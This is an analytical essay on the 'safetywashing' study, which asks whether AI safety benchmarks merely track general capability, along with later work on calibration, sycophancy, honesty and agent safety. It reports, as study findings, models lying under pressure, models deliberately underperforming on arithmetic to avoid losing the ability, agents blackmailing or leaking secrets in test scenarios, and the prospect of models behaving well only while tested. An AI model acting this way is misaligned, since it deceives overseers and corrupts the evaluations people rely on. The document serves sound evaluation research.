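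Scores on the older robustness tests mostly rise with general capability. AdvGLUE adds typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences to GLUE, a set of ordinary language tasks. Its correlation with capability is 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the same tasks without the attacks, so the attacks do little to make it measure something separate from capability. ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that are difficult for image classifiers, has a 97.9% correlation with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. The correlation is −41.8% when an attacker instead calculates small changes to each image to mislead the particular model. The study suggests that fixed sets of hard examples may be more open to safetywashing than attacks that adapt to the model.

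Tests of rule-following show a milder version of this pattern. On the RuLES benchmark, scores for following simple rules have a 41.6% correlation with capability, but the correlation is only 16.1% when a user tries to trick the model into breaking the rules.

Hendrycks had the idea for the study and made the main decisions about how to present it. He had also helped create several of its benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, which are among the twelve capability benchmarks. ETHICS, which he had built to study human values, and ImageNet-A, which he had built to study robustness, both correlated closely with capability. MACHIAVELLI, which he also helped create, uses text adventures to test whether agents seek power or cause harm, and its correlation with capability was −49.9%.

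The result for ETHICS is awkward for Hendrycks's earlier advice to model ethical concepts instead of task preferences. Even if ethical information is of little use for general tasks, general ability is evidently very useful for answering questions about ethics. "Safetywashing" suggests that tests of moral knowledge measure capability while tests of how a model tends to behave do not, but it warns readers not to rely on this distinction without measurements to confirm it.

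### Calibration, worked through

Calibration is the clearest example of how a reasonable metric can end up measuring capability. One common calibration metric, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the model's confidence in its answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The full version also includes the probabilities the model gave to the answers it did not choose.

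Take two models, both perfectly calibrated. The first always has 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. It misses by 0.4 when right and by 0.6 when wrong, so its score is

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

The second always has 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, which gives

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

The second model looks much better, although neither is miscalibrated at all. For a model with confidence *c* that is right a share *p* of the time, the score splits into two parts:

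(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first part measures calibration, and here it is 0 for both models. The second part, the refinement term, shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. A more accurate model can therefore get a lower (better) score despite worse calibration. If the second model reported 75% confidence while still being right 90% of the time, its score would be 0.15² + 0.09, or about 0.11, less than half the score of the weaker but perfectly calibrated model.

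Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error leaves out the Brier score's refinement term. It averages the calibration term over all levels of confidence and takes the square root. For calibration, the study measured correlations with accuracy on the same dataset instead of the capabilities score. Across chat models answering MMLU questions, performance on the Brier score correlates with accuracy at 95.5%, and performance on RMS calibration error at 20.1%. For image classifiers, the figures are 98.5% and 15.2%. The gap is smaller on PIQA, where the correlation for RMS calibration error is 47.9%, above the study's threshold for a low correlation. Rescaling the models' confidence lowers it to −7.0%, while the Brier score's correlation stays at 99.2%.

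The Brier score still works for comparing calibration methods on a single model whose accuracy stays the same, but it causes problems when a company uses it to compare an old model with a new one.

### Arguments that measurement did not bear out

For most areas, Ren and colleagues list "dubious intuitive arguments," written by Hendrycks, for and against working on them. On robustness to attacks, one argument holds that resisting rare, malicious inputs has little to do with average performance, much as resistance to poison doesn't make a person cleverer. Another holds that a superintelligent system would not fall for trivial tricks, so scaling will solve the problem. Both sound plausible, but a researcher could not have used either to predict that ANLI scores would correlate with capability while jailbreak resistance would not.

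The authors conclude from this that verbal arguments are a poor way to predict the correlations, and that researchers have to measure them instead. They also call alignment theory, by which they mean long chains of abstract reasoning about how deep learning will behave, "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding machine learning research on safety. They accept that speculation can identify risks, and credit early theorists with the idea of corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

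The evidence for the narrower claim is reasonably good, since tests of a single property often disagree and nobody can tell from a general argument about the property how each test will turn out. But nobody in the study tried to predict the correlations beforehand, and the measurements largely agree with what Hendrycks and Mazeika had argued in 2022, mostly in words, about truthfulness, task preferences and calibration.

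### A bitter lesson for safety research

The study's advice on what to work on draws on Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay on the history of AI. Sutton observed that researchers kept building human knowledge into their systems, which helped for a while, until general methods using far more computation overtook those systems. Chess researchers had spent years trying to capture how people understand the game before a program relying on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. He found the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thought researchers make this mistake because they treat the available computing power as fixed.

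Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers make a similar mistake when they fix the weaknesses of today's models. If a benchmark captures a real safety property and its scores rise with capability, future models will probably do better on it whether or not safety researchers work on it. Their time is better spent on problems that will remain or get worse, such as sycophancy. The problems in the 2021 roadmap were chosen on similar grounds, but without a measurement to support the choice. adamk and colleagues add that choosing the right problems may become urgent if AI begins to automate AI research, because there may be little computing power to spare for safety.

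A high correlation is a reason to leave a problem alone, but the argument also implies that safety researchers should try to produce one where it does not yet exist, and count that as success. If someone found a training method that made jailbreak resistance improve with scale, and developers adopted it widely, every later model would benefit and researchers could move on to other problems.

The authors expect the correlations to change. TruthfulQA scores seemed less correlated with scale among weaker models, and the authors think sycophancy scores may also become more correlated with scale as models improve. Although more capable models do better on many safety benchmarks, the authors don't claim that these models are safer overall, because they also contain more knowledge about weapons.

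### Causes and remedies

Ren and colleagues trace safetywashing to three causes. People tend to accept research as safety work if it comes from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher, even if they would consider the same work ordinary capabilities research had someone else done it. Companies want to look responsible, especially under public or regulatory scrutiny, and can report safety metrics that would have improved anyway. Researchers applying for grants have an incentive to describe capabilities work in terms of safety. The study offers little direct evidence of how common each cause is, though the Gemma results show that companies do report safety metrics of this kind.

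The 2024 study's first recommendation is that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark should report its capabilities correlation. Some later work does something similar. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models misuse dangerous abilities, includes a correlation with general capability, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audits safety benchmarks for AI agents.

They also want researchers to design benchmarks that are less correlated with capability, for instance by testing honesty or calibration instead of truthfulness as a whole. They doubt that researchers could simply keep the existing benchmarks and agree to compare safety methods only on the same model, because they don't expect such agreements to last once a benchmark becomes popular. Hendrycks had seen one fail. Early research on recognising blurred or noisy images used a metric that took a model's ordinary accuracy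 into account, but later researchers gradually stopped using it. With RMS calibration error, researchers need no such agreement, because its formula leaves out the part of the Brier score that rewards accuracy.

Finally, developers should claim that a model is safer only if they have improved its safety beyond what capability gains would have brought, and they should not use benchmarks that correlate highly with capabilities as evidence. They need to recheck these correlations because a new training technique can change them.

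## Whether the correlations show what the authors conclude

Under Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 rule, a researcher checks whether a technique that makes a model safer also makes it more capable. In the 2024 study, Ren and colleagues instead checked whether the more capable models in a group also scored higher on a safety benchmark. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other.

Suppose that five models, ordered from least to most capable, score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a safety benchmark. The capabilities correlation is 100%. A new technique then adds 5 points to the middle model's score without changing its general ability. The technique meets even the strict version of the 2022 rule, but the correlation is still 100% because a score of 65 doesn't change the ranking. If the technique added 15 points, the middle model would overtake the next one up, and the correlation would fall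 only to 90%. If all five developers then adopted it and every model gained 15 points, the correlation would return to 100%.

A low correlation also doesn't guarantee that safety research has no capabilities externalities. A researcher could make one model resist more jailbreaks by improving its reasoning, which would be a capabilities externality even if reasoning and jailbreak resistance were uncorrelated across models.

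GPQA scores correlate highly with general capability, but they measure how well models answer questions on their own. Scalable oversight experiments are meant to measure how often the people supervising a model reach the right answer. Ren and colleagues reply that current evaluations do not separate any safety benefit of this kind from general capability. That is a fair criticism of how people use the benchmark, but a correlation across models cannot show whether a particular oversight method works.

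The obvious remedy is to hold the model constant and compare only the methods. Ren and colleagues reply that this norm erodes once a benchmark becomes popular, but they base this on a few cases, such as the research on blurred images and Google DeepMind's use of BBQ. They also mention that holding the model constant is still common in research on detecting unusual inputs. The norm evidently fails sometimes, and perhaps more often when a company has a product to advertise.

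### The choice of models

A commenter on the forum summary by adamk and colleagues objected that the correlations reflect the history of AI development more than the benchmarks themselves. More capable models tend to be newer, and developers have presumably given newer models more safety training as well. A safety score could then rise with capability even if neither affected the other. If developers start removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, safety scores on tests such as WMDP will also begin to rise with capability. A researcher who wanted a low correlation for a new benchmark could get one by including more models with special safety training.

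Khoja, the co-author who answered, conceded most of this. He wrote that the correlations do not show a causal link, that they depend on both the models and the capability benchmarks, and that they may not hold for stronger models or new safety techniques. He defended them as a practical starting point for identifying which safety problems will persist with scale. An earlier draft had put more emphasis on *model class*, the mix of training techniques behind a model. He thought the method made most sense for models of a single class, or even a single family.

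The study's own data allow a partial check of the commenter's explanation, because base models have not had the later training that makes chat models safer. If that training produced the correlations, they should mostly disappear among base models. But the correlation falls only from 81.2% to 69.7% for TruthfulQA and from 78.7% to 64.2% for MT-Bench, so the objection seems largely wrong about these benchmarks. It seems right about jailbreak resistance, where the correlation is far more negative for base models than for chat models and the later training probably matters a great deal.

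Another commenter asked what the authors meant by "slope", which they treat as a second condition for safetywashing but do not define in their methods section. If it means the slope of a regression line, then for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation it equals

correlation × (spread of benchmark scores ÷ spread of capabilities scores).

The spread of capabilities scores is the same for every benchmark, so once the correlation is known, the slope adds only how much the models' scores on that benchmark vary. The commenter suggested reporting that variation directly. A co-author agreed that this would be more natural and said the team had not thought closely about slopes. The slopes in the study are also hard to interpret. For TruthfulQA, they are 30.8 for base models and 38.2 for chat models. These can't be percentage points per unit of the capabilities score, because the chat models span more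 than twelve units, and a slope of 38.2 would then imply a rise of more than 450 percentage points.

### How precise the figures are

With only 26 chat models, chance has a lot of room. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a correlation *r* is to convert it to

½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)),

add and subtract 1.96/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of models, and convert the results back. For a correlation of 40%, the study's cut-off for "low", this gives 0.42 ± 0.41, or a 95% interval from about 1.5% to 68%. (The calculation is not the study's, and it is only approximate for rank correlations.) A benchmark measured at 40% could therefore be almost unrelated to capability, or about as closely related to it as the capability benchmarks are to one another.

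The same calculation leaves the high correlations clearly above the cut-off. TruthfulQA's, for example, is between 62% and 91%. Benchmarks near the cut-off are harder to classify. AdvGLUE++, a version of AdvGLUE with stronger attacks, has a correlation of 45.8%, and Discrim-Eval, a test of bias in decisions such as loan approvals, has one of 33.2%. These fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, but 26 models are too few to show that the two correlations differ.

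Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if each model were independent evidence. Several of the 26 are different sizes of the same model, such as Llama-3 8B and 70B, and share much of their training. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) accounts for this by resampling whole model families instead of single models when estimating uncertainty.

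*Safety, or Just Capability?*, the 2026 audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, shows how misleading a correlation across a few models can be. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks it covers, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether they are unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had an 85% correlation with MMLU scores among the first nine models tested, but only 16% among 20 models. The audit also found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −64% across seven models, but this became +2% across 18. In a quarter of the random groups of seven drawn from those 18, the correlation was at least 50% in one direction or the other.

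### Strongly negative correlations

Chat models' scores on WMDP's biosecurity questions have a correlation of −87.5% with capability, which is below 40% but still strong. Reversing the models' capability ranking would nearly reproduce their ranking on WMDP. For this reason, Desai and colleagues ignore the sign of a correlation when they test whether a benchmark measures something other than its label. One of their examples is a fairness test in which a model predicts from personal details whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year. A model that knows more about real patterns of inequality may make more unequal predictions, so its knowledge can lower its fairness score.

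Ren and colleagues conclude that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing, and they are right that a company can't improve its score by training a more capable model. But it could improve its score by releasing a weaker one, which would not be progress in safety research. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may be judged worse than the much older GPT-2 simply because GPT-2 could never have helped anyone design a weapon.

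A fairer test compares a model with others of equal capability. Measuring how far a model scores above the trend line, as in the anomaly detection example, does this even when the trend slopes downwards. A developer makes progress on WMDP if its model knows less about weapons than equally capable models, even if it knows more than last year's model.

### From "correlated" to "scale will fix it"

The advice to leave highly correlated problems alone applies only if the benchmark meaningfully captures the safety property. In a footnote to the forum summary, adamk and colleagues acknowledge that a high correlation might instead mean that the benchmark fails to capture the property, including the ways the property could diverge from capability. The correlation can be the same in both cases, but they call for opposite responses. If truthfulness improves with capability, safety researchers can work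 on something else. If the truthfulness test has turned into a general knowledge quiz, nobody knows whether models are becoming more truthful in the sense that matters, and somebody should build a better test.

Honesty is the best-documented case. Several people who worked on the 2024 study, including Hendrycks, later built a test that separates honesty from accuracy, as the study had recommended. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's own belief and is meant to be taken as true. The prompt in each of the 1,500 test cases gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement. The researchers also ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. Another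 language model identifies what the tested model claimed under pressure, and the researchers compare that claim with the belief.

Of 30 leading models, none was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Anyone who had concluded from TruthfulQA that scale would make models honest would have been badly wrong about these models.

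Part of the negative correlation for honesty may come from the scoring. A model's honesty score is the share of cases in which it does not lie, and a model is not counted as lying when it has no consistent belief. Larger models hold consistent beliefs more often, so they have more chances to be counted as lying. Suppose two models each lie in half of the cases where they have a belief, but the smaller has one in 60% of cases and the larger in 90%. The smaller lies in 30% of all cases and the larger in 45%, so their honesty scores are 70% and 55%, although they are equally inclined to lie. Still, this effect gives no reason to think that honesty improves with scale.

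A score can also rise because a model recognises the test. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of methods for evaluating AI safety, lists safetywashing among the field's problems but offers no new correlations. The *Limitations* section of the review's web version has a more useful case, in which several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, deliberately did badly at arithmetic after reading that good results would lead developers to remove the ability. That was a test of capability, and the researchers had told the models what was at stake. But a model that can do this could presumably also behave well for the length of a safety test, and a more capable one would be better at it. The benchmark would then correlate highly with capability because more capable models were better at appearing safe.

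### Whether sycophancy followed truthfulness

In 2021, larger language models repeated more misconceptions, so a researcher applying the 2024 method would have classed truthfulness as a problem that scale makes worse. That trend reversed in even larger models, and adamk and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect a similar reversal for sycophancy.

On questions of fact, more capable models now seem to be less sycophantic, the opposite of what the 2024 study found. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 open models on about 42,000 questions with short, checkable answers. They asked each question alone and then with a user's opinion attached, either right or wrong. Their sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that a model gives up when the user suggests a wrong one. More accurate models gave up fewer, with a correlation of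 −0.73 between accuracy and sycophancy. On the 2024 study's scale, where higher means safer, that correlation would be +73%, compared with the −66.8% that Ren and colleagues found.

Further scaling may not eliminate the problem. Most of the improvement came between 1 and 10 billion parameters and then levelled off, but a single correlation across all sizes doesn't show this. Users' suggestions still influenced every model. The wording of the suggestions also mattered. When the user wrote "we think" and asked what "we" think the answer is, average accuracy under wrong suggestions fell to 28%, 29 points below the level with no suggestion. (Seo and colleagues caution that this wording may lead the model to continue a scenario instead of giving its own view.) Larger models were also no better at correcting their own mistakes when the user suggested another wrong answer.

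*SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports an even stronger correlation, −0.96, between sycophancy and the logarithm of model size among small models that score pictures of fantasy characters. But the reported significance level implies a sample of only six models, and scoring a picture too generously is a different failing from giving in to a user.

*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) provides evidence on the other side by comparing six languages within each model. It counts only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so that wrong answers due to ignorance aren't counted as sycophancy. Models tended to give in more often in the languages they were better at. On MMLU questions, the correlation between accuracy in a language and sycophancy in it was 0.83 for both a Llama model and a GPT model.

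These results are compatible with those of Seo and colleagues, since a larger model can give in less than a smaller one and still give in most in its best language. But they count against the simple idea that competence makes models more resistant. One possible explanation is that developers train models to please users mainly in the languages the models know best.

None of the three repeats the 2024 sycophancy test on newer models, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. The change from −66.8% to about +73% could reflect better models, better training, or the switch to questions with checkable answers. Earlier sycophancy research often used opinion questions, where agreeing with the user is easier to excuse.

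### Wider tests on newer models

Desai and colleagues came closest to replicating the study. They ran 53 open and closed models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and discarded those whose scores were unreliable or barely varied, leaving 48. They then grouped the benchmarks by what each is supposed to measure. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to one another, and for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relation was strongly negative. The broad pattern was the same for models released before and after October 2024, so the 2024 finding does not seem to depend on that year's open models.

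Tests of refusal were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and general ability did not fully explain either tendency.

The 2024 study found low correlations for the three bias tests in its main comparison, but Desai and colleagues reach a less comforting result. In the newer data, accuracy on BBQ is more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests. In one of BBQ's questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. This matters because accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish for a new commercial model.

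They also found that benchmarks with the same answer format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model, resembled each other more than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. The 2024 study did not separate out this effect. Many of the twelve tests behind its capabilities score are multiple choice, so the shared format may raise a multiple-choice safety test's correlation with that score. This may partly explain why TruthfulQA's correlation can be so much lower when models write their own answers.

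The results for AI agents are weaker and less settled. *Safety, or Just Capability?* measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, and compared it with how reliably models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, the correlation was −44%, so more capable models tended to behave worse. Adding newer models, for a total of 40, changed it to −16%. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 8% to 34% as the group grew. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. If the rise in the jailbreak correlation is real, it is what Ren and colleagues hoped for when they asked for training methods that make safety improve with scale.

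The same audit supports Khoja's advice to compare like with like. Within a single developer's models, the correlations between capability and these two kinds of safety varied in sign. They averaged close to zero for blackmail and leaking (−14%) and somewhat higher for jailbreaks (26%). Models of similar capability from different developers differed considerably. After adjusting for capability, the auditors found that the developer accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half of it in resisting jailbreaks. Each developer contributed only a few models, and MMLU and GPQA may miss the abilities that matter for agents. But if the pattern holds, a model's safety on these tests depends heavily on its developer's choices, and a correlation across all models obscures their effect.
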